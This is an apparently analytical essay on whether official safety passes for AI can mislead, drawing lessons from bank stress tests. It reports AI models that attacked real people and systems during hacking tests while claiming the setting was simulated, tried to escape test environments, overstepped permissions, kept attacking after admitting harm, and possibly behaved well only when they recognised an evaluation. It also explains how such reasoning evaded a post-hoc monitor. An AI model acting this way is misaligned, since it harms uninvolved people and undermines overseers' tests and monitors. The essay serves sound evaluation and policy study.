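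Anthropic withdrew that explanation on 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that the internet was real, and had pursued their task recklessly. Anthropic's researchers were most worried about Claude Mythos 5, which wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation.

To check whether that statement explained the behaviour, the researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from chosen points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs of a real environment made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but made no meaningful difference to what it did. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model pieces of the evidence without the rest of the record, the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a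 real system. Awareness of being tested, in the usual sense, can't explain this result, since short of unambiguous evidence the model kept attacking whether or not the signs pointed to a test.

Most important for certification, Anthropic wrote in the same post that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Misalignment here means behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions.

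In these audits, an AI system invents situations and plays the users and software that the model deals with. Anthropic reports the results in a document that accompanies each release. The audits weren't careless, and earlier ones had caught milder versions of the same faults. One model had talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and another had searched a computer for users' passwords. But the auditors had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and offered no permitted way to succeed. This was a gap in coverage, like the Federal Reserve's omission of rising interest rates from its stress tests, and more runs of the existing tests would not have filled it.

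Anthropic also discounted a weak warning. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on tasks designed to teach it to respect limits, for instance by accepting that a job was impossible. The version without this practice did slightly worse in the alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs and its scores were comparable to those of an earlier model. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it much more usable. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out those tasks was a mistake.

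The episode shows that a competent tester with full access to a model can miss a serious fault, and an official tester with less access could presumably miss one too. It is not a case of a regulator wrongly passing a model, because the developer ran these audits itself and no government had certified Mythos 5.

After the incidents, Anthropic built three simulated tests and ran them on eight of its models. In the first, the model could solve a hacking exercise only by going outside the permitted scope. In the second, it could finish various tasks only by probing or breaking out of its test environment. The third imitated part of an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out during a test in July on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The table gives the share of runs in which Anthropic recorded the behaviour for six of the models, from older to newer.

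| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the test environment | Imitated Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The models' ranking depends heavily on the test. Mythos 5 was by far the worst in the hacking exercise, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out more often in the second test. All the models had a perfect record in the third test, so a tester who had run only that one would have passed Mythos 5.

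The third test could still catch a bad model. Anthropic had deliberately trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in conditions that rewarded cheating, and the variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs. A control like this is a good way to check whether a test is lenient, because a test that a known bad model passes offers no reassurance. But catching the variant shows only that the test detects the kind of fault the researchers planted.

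The newest models also compare better with Mythos 5 than with their other predecessors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 committed severely harmful acts in about a third of the runs of the hacking exercise, more often than Sonnet 4.6 did. Anthropic warns that all these rates are probably too high, because its auditing system tries to provoke bad behaviour, and says it doesn't know how often such situations arise in real use.

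### Two explanations for the same improvement

In July 2026, UK AISI had an incident during a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times on several models. It found that in 10 runs a model had acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. In the worst case, it targeted the maintainer of an unrelated software project. Investigators found no actual harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

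AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the worst run from a particular point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

The 83% comes from replays that each began partway through a run that had ended in an attack, so it is not the rate at which Mythos 5 attacks strangers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the figure for the whole exercise as 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. Replays are useful for comparing models, but a model that continues another's work starts from a position it might never have reached by itself.

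Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) used a related method in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks and cut it off just before a decisive step. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. In one set of trials, the model continued the task with simulated tools, and in the other, the researchers asked it directly whether continuing would do harm.

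After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it still attacked in every trial, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they had said an attack would do harm. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

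This is a problem for any evaluation that relies on questions, because Mythos 5 would have given the right answer if a tester had asked whether it should attack a stranger.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and never attacked in this experiment. Järviniemi and colleagues think that its better record than earlier Anthropic models "may be partially explained" by the greater awareness in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment because it recognised simulations so often that they couldn't be confident in the results.

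Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models attacked far less often. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised the evaluation. These explanations are compatible, since neither body claimed that its own was the only one, although XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents them as a disagreement.

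A model being tested may conclude that the people and systems around it are fake and treat that as permission to attack, or it may conclude that somebody is examining its conduct and behave well. In its simulated hacking exercise, Anthropic found that its newer models reached the first conclusion less often than Mythos 5 did. AISI found that they showed more signs of the second. Both changes reduce the measured number of attacks, but only the first change would clearly make the models safer around real people.

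The formula given earlier shows how much awareness would have to explain. Suppose that a newer model is no better than Mythos 5 when it doesn't recognise a test, and never attacks when it does. To bring the rate of attack down from 83% to 13%, it would have to recognise the test in

1 − 13 ÷ 83 = 84%

of replays. That is a lot, so awareness is unlikely to be the whole explanation unless recognition is very common. A smaller share could easily account for part of the drop. Nobody can settle the matter by counting remarks in the chain of thought if, as in the six open models, most of the signal never appears there.

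Anthropic has some direct evidence for the training explanation. Its researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from the middle of training and trained it further with more of the tasks that teach a model to respect limits. They then scored its reasoning for bias from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model and 5.2 for the model at the point where the two versions split. Scores had also improved in later models before Anthropic began tracking this bias, so the company can't have been training its models to pass that test.

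This is good evidence that training changes how a model does on the test. But the scores come from simulated situations, and training on alignment tasks might also teach a model to recognise an alignment test. Schoen and colleagues faced the same problem with o3. A more informative experiment would shift the newer models' internal state towards that of real use, as researchers did with the type hints, and then measure how often the models attack. If the rate stayed low, that would be much stronger evidence that their conduct had improved.

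The two analyses were also not fully independent, although they were published separately. AISI and Anthropic shared and discussed their findings, which probably improved both. AISI simulated the model's tools with its own version of Petri, software that Anthropic developed and released. If Petri simulates some part of the world badly, both organizations could make the same mistake. AISI has given METR the records so that METR can do its own review.

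### Tests that found problems and stopped releases

Testing has also had successes, though they get less attention than failures. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release the model and ran the tests itself, so it could easily have given the model an easy pass. As with the American bank stress test of 2009, results that hurt the tested institution are some evidence that the test isn't a formality.

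The incidents also changed how Anthropic trains and tests its models. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had resumed most of one kind of training after adding new monitoring, but had kept some high-risk training tasks on hold until staff could review them by hand. The simulated tests in the table are now a standard part of its checks before a release. UK AISI also reported that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6, though it noted that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios.

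Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model's frequent remarks that it was being tested made the evaluations unreliable. An official body that had promised a certificate by a certain date would find it harder to refuse.

A test that finds bad behaviour is more useful evidence than one that finds none, because it shows that the model can behave that way and leaves doubt only about how often it would do so in use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A test may be too harsh if the model attacks a person only because the person is fake, but this objection deserves little weight because Mythos 5 called real people fake.

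Some testers already use experience after release as evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It considered several of the supporting claims weak, but was more confident in the conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Counting incidents is reasonable, but people can count only the ones they have found. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during an exercise in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't discover this until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the run. A later search of about 481 million found no other cases as severe. The incident doesn't overturn METR's conclusion, because it involved an unfinished version in a hacking exercise without the usual safeguards. But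 a few weeks without a known incident are weaker evidence if a break-in can go unnoticed for seven months.

### The assumptions behind a pass

Most of these problems involve assumptions that a tester has to make before a good result means anything. *Declare and Justify* (2024), by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an early account of these assumptions. It mainly covers tests of what a model can do, and identifies three core assumptions for models that already exist.

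Concluding from tests that a model is safe requires three assumptions. The first is that the testers have thought of all the important ways the model could cause harm. Anthropic's audits failed here because nobody had thought of an impossible exercise with a live internet connection. The second is that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the real danger, so that a model that can't do them couldn't do the real thing either. The third is that the testers brought out the model's full ability, which is doubtful if they had only a few days with it.

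Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulators should make developers state and justify these assumptions. If a developer can't, its project should stop, as it would if tests had found an unacceptable danger. They also think that many of the assumptions can't be justified well at present, so the proposal would halt a good deal of development. People who believe the risks are modest will find that far too strict, while those who believe they are catastrophic will reply that an unjustified assumption is no reason to go ahead. Even readers who reject the penalty can accept the requirement to state and justify assumptions, because outsiders could see from a published list what a pass depends on.

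Tests of how a model behaves need more assumptions than tests of what it can do. Anthropic's discussion of how to interpret its audits gives two. Something like the test situation must be able to arise in real use, and the model must behave in the audit as it would outside it. Anthropic was asking how much to worry about a bad result, but a good result, such as the 300 clean runs in the earlier example, depends on the same assumptions. A model that recognises audits may behave differently during them. UK AISI is trying to reduce that risk with more realistic tests, and describes a tool that imitates a coding assistant at work inside an AI company.

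Testers must also examine the same system that people use. In the 2026 incidents the two differed, and the tests looked worse than ordinary use would because Anthropic's released models run with safeguards that block hacking. The company checked its hacking filters against the three incidents it disclosed in July, and all three would have triggered them.

A monitor that checks for problems afterwards did less well. When Anthropic ran it on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

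## How far the comparison between banks and AI holds

In late 2024 Microsoft began asking what AI testing could learn from other industries. It brought together experts from eight fields, including aviation, medicines and nuclear power, and commissioned a case study on bank stress tests from Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia University. Microsoft sells AI systems, so it has an interest in how governments test them, but Judge's main point is not especially convenient for an AI company.

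Judge argues that the 2009 American test could be rigorous because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalise any bank that couldn't raise enough money itself. She calls this critical to the test's credibility, because regulators hesitate to run a public test that might produce bad news unless they can limit the damage. Barr, who worked at the Treasury at the time, made the same point in a speech (Federal Reserve, 2025).

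Judge (2020), in *Stress Testing During Times of War*, applies the argument to Europe. In 2010 the European authorities had no power to recapitalise banks on a large scale, and everyone knew it, so an accurate test could have set off a crisis they couldn't stop. She offers this as one explanation for the favourable results. She also writes that markets hardly responded to them. That is true over the following six months, but shares in the tested banks rose by about 5% in the first week, so some investors were probably reassured for a while.

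Judge also points out that in 2009 investors assumed the worst about anything they didn't know, so accurate information calmed them. An official pass for an AI system has the same justification only if people fear that system more than they should. If they already trust it too much, a pass makes them trust it even more.

Microsoft's staff had hoped that one of the eight fields would provide part of the answer for AI, but the company found that none applied perfectly. It thought genome editing and nanoscience were closer to AI than most, because their risks depend heavily on how people use the technology. It groups bank stress tests with cybersecurity, as fields where testing mainly produces insight about risk instead of triggering enforcement (Microsoft's summary of the case studies). This describes the EU tests since 2016 fairly well but understates the force of the American ones, whose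 results can raise a bank's capital requirement by billions of dollars. Microsoft has a reason to prefer the gentler description, since it might one day fail a test itself.

Nathan Barnard drew lessons for AI from bank stress tests in *What we can learn from stress testing for AI regulation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that he later discussed on a podcast. His main worry is that AI companies will pay their own evaluators, as banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds. Some agencies also helped design the bonds they rated, which made good ratings almost certain. He recommends keeping the details of AI tests secret and giving the tester independence like a central bank's, though he doubts that the United States would create such a body for AI.

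The contrast between the Federal Reserve and OFHEO shows that independence helps. It protects a tester from pressure, but an independent tester can still overlook risks. The Federal Reserve was independent throughout the years when its stress tests assumed that interest rates would fall or stay near zero.

### Reading a pass too broadly

A mistaken pass does its full damage in four steps. People take the pass to mean more than it does, they rely on it, the hidden weakness comes to light, and they stop believing the tester's later warnings. The evidence from banking is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

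There is strong evidence that officials and the public read too much into passes, including outside the episodes in which banks failed. David Aikman, a former Bank of England official, argues in a 2026 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre that stress tests risk turning into "implicit certification". In 2016 the Bank of England reported that its test had revealed inadequate capital at three banks. By 2021 it was describing the test as a "cross-check" on its existing judgement that the system was resilient.

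The 2021 scenario assumed a fall in world output about seven standard deviations from the historical average, but the banks' combined capital ratio fell by only five or six percentage points and every major bank passed. Aikman finds this result implausible. The test assumed that funding markets would keep working, and it left out the collapse of large foreign banks. A market-based estimate of the kind Acharya and colleagues used put the banks' shortfall at £50–60 billion.

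British banks may simply have become very strong, though Aikman considers and rejects this explanation. Market-based estimates also have a poor record in good times, as in Ireland before 2007. But Aikman's evidence about the Bank's official wording is hard to dismiss, because the Bank used a result that depended on optimistic assumptions to support a conclusion it had already reached.

A pass would be even easier to misread for an AI system than for a bank. A bank's result concerns only its capital in one recession. A general-purpose model might pass a test of its hacking ability and then give medical advice, sort job applications and write legal letters, none of which the test covered. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored privacy and jobs. But people may instead overlook the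 omission and assume that someone checked those risks.

### Relying on the pass

The evidence that people relied on banks' passing results is mixed. Professional investors were mostly not misled by the 2011 European stress test. Bankia's small shareholders may have trusted it, but nobody has shown that they did. Reliance is best documented among officials, since Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors looked less closely at its interest-rate risk after years of satisfactory ratings. People who can't check a result, or who have other things to do, seem most likely to accept it without question.

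Most buyers of AI systems, such as a hospital or a small business choosing software, cannot look at a share price to see what thousands of sceptical investors think of a model. The experiments on labels suggest that a seal from a trusted institution can raise trust, though not in every case.

A pass may also lead people to take more risk. Aikman suggests that banks and investors who keep hearing that a crisis is very unlikely may spend less effort watching for one. Similarly, a company might let a model read its files while staff approve every action, then let it send payments by itself after an official pass. The same faults in the model could then do much more damage.

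Outsiders can check AI models more easily than they could check banks, because anyone can try out a model after its release, but nobody outside AIB could open its loan files. Microsoft points to cybersecurity, where independent researchers look for faults in products and report them privately to the companies, which sometimes pay for the information. A similar practice in AI could quickly reveal that a model had been wrongly passed as safe. It would work less well for models that only selected organisations can use, or for bad behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

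### Whether the weakness comes to light

The mistakes in passing weak banks became public quickly. Ireland needed a rescue four months after its banks passed, and Dexia needed one three months after it passed. Weak institutions can survive much longer when markets are rising, as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did, but a bank that can't pay its depositors eventually has to close or publicly ask for help.

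An AI failure may never become public. If hiring software wrongly rejects someone, that person sees only the rejection. Even when someone notices harm, the developer can blame the customer's instructions or how the system was set up. The European Commission similarly defended Dexia's stress-test pass by pointing to events after the test. Anthropic also blamed its models' break-ins mostly on operational failures until it investigated further.

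If failures stay hidden, a lenient tester can keep a good reputation. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a strict and a lenient tester, that the strict one passes 2 weak systems out of 100, the lenient one passes 19, and the public is 80% sure that the tester is strict. If each weak system has an even chance of failing publicly within a year, a lenient tester has about one chance in 500,000 of getting through the year without a public failure. If the chance for each system is only 5%, the probability of a clean year is

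0.95¹⁹ = 38%

For the strict tester it is 0.95², or 90%. After a clean year the public's belief that the tester is strict becomes

(0.8 × 0.90) ÷ (0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.38) = 0.72 ÷ 0.796 = 90%

The lenient tester therefore has more than a one-in-three chance of ending the year with a better reputation than it had before, and a better one than it deserves. This weakens the pressure that is supposed to keep testers honest. The economic models in which a supervisor worries about its reputation assume that depositors eventually find out whether a bank was sound.

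### Whether people ignore later warnings

Banking offers little direct support for the claim that a mistaken pass makes people ignore later warnings. The studies of share prices mostly measured whether investors believed reassuring results, and investors who doubt a pass may still believe a fail. If a tester known to be lenient fails a bank, the bank is probably in serious trouble. Five months after passing Dexia, the EBA told large banks that they needed about €115 billion in extra capital, and its lenient record was no reason to think that figure was too high.

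People take warnings less seriously when they think the tester is incompetent or political, and this is a bigger danger in AI than in banking. A tester that misses a dangerous ability because it had four days and poor tools will seem unable to measure it at all, and critics could use that against its next warning. Many warnings about AI also concern harm that hasn't happened yet, so the tester can't point to losses as the EBA could point to the market price of Greek bonds. And people won't be reassured if a lenient tester says nothing about a new model.

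### Reasons to be lenient

A bank supervisor can defend leniency by arguing that publishing bad results may start a run and destroy a bank that would otherwise have recovered. AI testers mostly lack this defense, because a model doesn't get worse when people learn that it failed. If the developer hasn't released the model, the company loses sales and the public loses any benefits the model would have provided.

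The difference is smaller for some findings. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, but that tests of frontier models soon would. Officials could then have a good reason to classify a failing result, so outsiders would learn only which models passed. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses already use would also be disruptive, so a tester might hesitate to require it, much as supervisors hesitated to expose a large bank.

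AI testers have their own reasons to be lenient. A bank can't refuse to show its accounts to its supervisor, but AI companies usually decide for each release whether to give evaluators access, and require a non-disclosure agreement when they do. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may get less time with the next model. Few people have the expertise to test these systems, and many of them work for the companies. Aikman describes senior stress-test officials as part of a small circle that eventually includes the firms they regulate, and he thinks causing disruption brings few career rewards. AI testers probably face the same pressure when their staff could earn far more at the companies they test.

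Competition between countries also works differently in banking and AI. Barnard found no sign that countries weakened their bank stress tests to attract business. Many countries adopted such tests because the American one had calmed markets, and he suspects that central bankers don't think in terms of undercutting each other. A weak bank also threatens its own country first. In AI, politicians tend to see a strict test as helping foreign rivals. That worry helped delay even President Trump's voluntary order on AI security.

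AI testers have one advantage over bank supervisors, which is that a bad finding doesn't reflect on their own earlier decisions. A supervisor that finds widespread weakness is admitting that it allowed the weakness to develop, and Aikman blames this conflict for some of the optimism in stress tests. He contrasts these tests with a 2020 test by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which does not supervise banks. The IMF found that about 30% of the world's most important banks would fall below a capital ratio of 8%, though it used its own scenario, so the comparison isn't exact. AISI and the American centre are in a similar position to the IMF because neither licenses models. They would lose this advantage if governments gave them the power to approve releases.

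### What happens after a fail

When a bank fails a test, the supervisor can say how much money would fix the problem. In 2009 supervisors required the weak American banks to raise that sum, and private investors supplied nearly all of it. The requirement applied to every weak bank, so none could gain an advantage by staying weak.

A developer can't fix a failed safety test by raising capital, as a bank can. It can retrain the model, add filters or limit who may use it, but if the model has learned to recognise tests, the developer can't be sure how much of any improvement is real. It can withhold an unreleased model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and switch off a released model that runs on its own computers. But if it has published the model's files for download, nobody can recall the copies. The case for testing before release is therefore stronger in AI than in banking, where the tests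 cover only banks that are already operating.

Judge proposes giving bank regulators a standing power to guarantee debts for a limited time, so that they can act quickly while the legislature decides which banks to rescue and on what terms. An AI version might be a power to delay a release for a few months while the developer and the government work out a longer-term answer. Testers could then report bad results knowing that something could be done about them. But the delay would apply to one company at a time, and a company that had to wait while its competitors released their systems would fight it hard.

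### The case for official passes

The best argument for official safety passes for AI is that without them people have only the developer's word. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published policies for handling severe risks by December 2025. The policies commit them to testing whether their models are approaching dangerous levels of ability. The companies choose the thresholds for those levels and usually run the tests themselves.

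Banking gives good reasons to distrust self-assessment. When SVB's internal test showed a shortage of cash, the bank changed the test's assumptions. According to Judge, Japan's government put public money into banks in the 1990s while still relying on the banks' own overly optimistic assessments of their loans. Officials did not make their own, much gloomier estimates until the early 2000s, and these showed where the problems lay. By then Japan had spent a decade growing slowly with a weak banking system. Official checks would have been useful much earlier, even if the first had been too lenient.

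A lenient official standard can also improve. The Federal Reserve's scenarios grow harsher when the economy is strong and can change as officials notice new risks, as Barr explained in a 2023 speech published by the Bank for International Settlements. Yale researchers Feldberg and Metrick credit stress tests with helping American banks double their capital. In Europe, the reported capital shortfall rose from €3.5 billion in 2010 to €115 billion by the end of 2011. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) expresses the hope that outside auditors' standards for AI will similarly improve as people learn from real-world outcomes.

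Stress tests don't improve automatically, though. In July 2019, Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chair, warned that if the tests didn't evolve, they risked "breeding complacency from both supervisors and banks" (quoted in Tarullo 2024). The Federal Reserve's repeated assumption that interest rates would not rise suggests that he was right. Informa Connect, a trade site, complains that the 2026 scenario still couldn't detect a bank with SVB's problem. It exaggerates when it implies that nothing has changed, since the Federal Reserve has tried out scenarios with rising rates, but the main test still assumes that rates fall.

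Most of these benefits come from official testing and the power to act on the results, and don't require anyone to announce a pass. European banks raised capital before the 2011 test because they expected supervisors to publish bad results. The argument for announcing a pass is more practical. A regulator that controls releases eventually has to say yes or no, and a hospital administrator can't be expected to interpret a hundred pages of test results. If officials refuse to give a simple answer, companies and private certifiers will, and the history of TRUSTe's website seals suggests that their answers may be worse.

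### Comparing the remedies

The table compares the usual remedies for false assurance by the problem that each could prevent.

| Remedy | What it could prevent | Record in banking | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow wording | Reading a pass too broadly | CEBS published careful caveats and then called the system resilient | Companies can drop the caveats from their advertising |
| Expiry dates | Relying on a pass after the system has changed | Yearly tests became normal, but SVB's group took them every other year | A new test with the same gap finds nothing new |
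| Published assumptions | Weaknesses staying hidden | Investors used the data published in 2011 to judge banks for themselves | Developers may train models to suit the test |
| Results without a pass or fail | Reading a pass too broadly | The EBA has done this since 2016, but people can apply an old pass mark | Buyers and regulators still need a yes or no |
| A tester able to deliver a fail | Leniency, and warnings that nobody acts on | The United States in 2009 and the ECB in 2014 both reported large shortfalls | Needs guaranteed access and a power to delay releases |

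Narrow wording is easy to adopt but weak by itself, as CEBS's caveats showed. A rule against advertising a review as government approval, like the one for American brokers, would make the wording harder to ignore. Certifying a particular use instead of a model would also help. According to Microsoft, Singapore has run a pilot that paired companies using AI with testers who examined the systems in use.

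Expiry dates on safety certificates limit the risk from changes made after a system is tested. Suppose that a developer updates a certified system every month, and each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault that the test would catch. After a year without a new test, the chance that the system has such a fault is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. If the certificate lasts three months and renewal requires a new test, the chance never rises above about 6%. Expiry dates don't reduce the risk from faults that the test can't detect.

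*Stress Tests* (Basak, Choudhary and Zhou, 2022) shows, in a model of bank runs, that testing more often can substitute for testing more strictly. But the tests in the model are meant to persuade creditors not to run, and a persuasive test may still be wrong. Frequent testing also costs money. An essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) recommends yearly tests for the largest banks and a test every other year for the next tier, the schedule that delayed SVB's first test until 2024. An expiry date on a certificate works only if the certificate really lapses. According to Microsoft's experts, drug companies don't always carry out the studies that regulators require after approval, partly because the incentives are tied to entering the market.

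Testers can publish a test's assumptions without publishing its questions. If developers know the exact tasks, they can prepare a model for them, which is why Barnard wants secrecy and the Systemic Risk Centre's essay warns against too much disclosure. Outsiders can spot a gap without seeing the tasks if they know, for instance, that the testers had four days, that nobody tried an impossible exercise with a live internet connection, or that interest rates fall in every scenario. Publishing the assumptions doesn't guarantee that anyone will object, since the Federal Reserve's scenarios were public for years, but it lets people discover a weakness before it causes a failure.

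Testers who don't give a pass or fail could still report more than a list of scores. Aikman recommends reverse stress tests, which start from a disaster and work back to what would cause it. For Harbour Bank, the tester would ask how far bond prices must fall, and how many depositors must leave, before the bank runs out of money. AISI did something similar when it added facts to Mythos 5's notes to find out how much evidence would make the model stop attacking. Sixteen additional facts were not enough. That result is more useful than a pass rate, and nobody could mistake it for a certificate.

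Only the last remedy addresses the leniency itself, but it needs more than a rule that the tester may say no. In *Stress Testing Governance*, Van Loo (2022) describes how American agencies simulated a pandemic spreading from China the year before Covid-19 and a hurricane striking New Orleans months before Katrina. He argues that such exercises too often do little to improve readiness. An AI tester would likewise need someone able and willing to act on a bad result, as the Treasury was in 2009.

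A tester with the power to approve releases would also have more to lose from admitting a mistake, because it would be responsible for every approval. One body could instead test models and publish its findings, while another decides on releases. The IMF's harsher results are modest evidence that this separation helps. The deciding body could still ignore the tester's findings, but the public would be able to see that it had.
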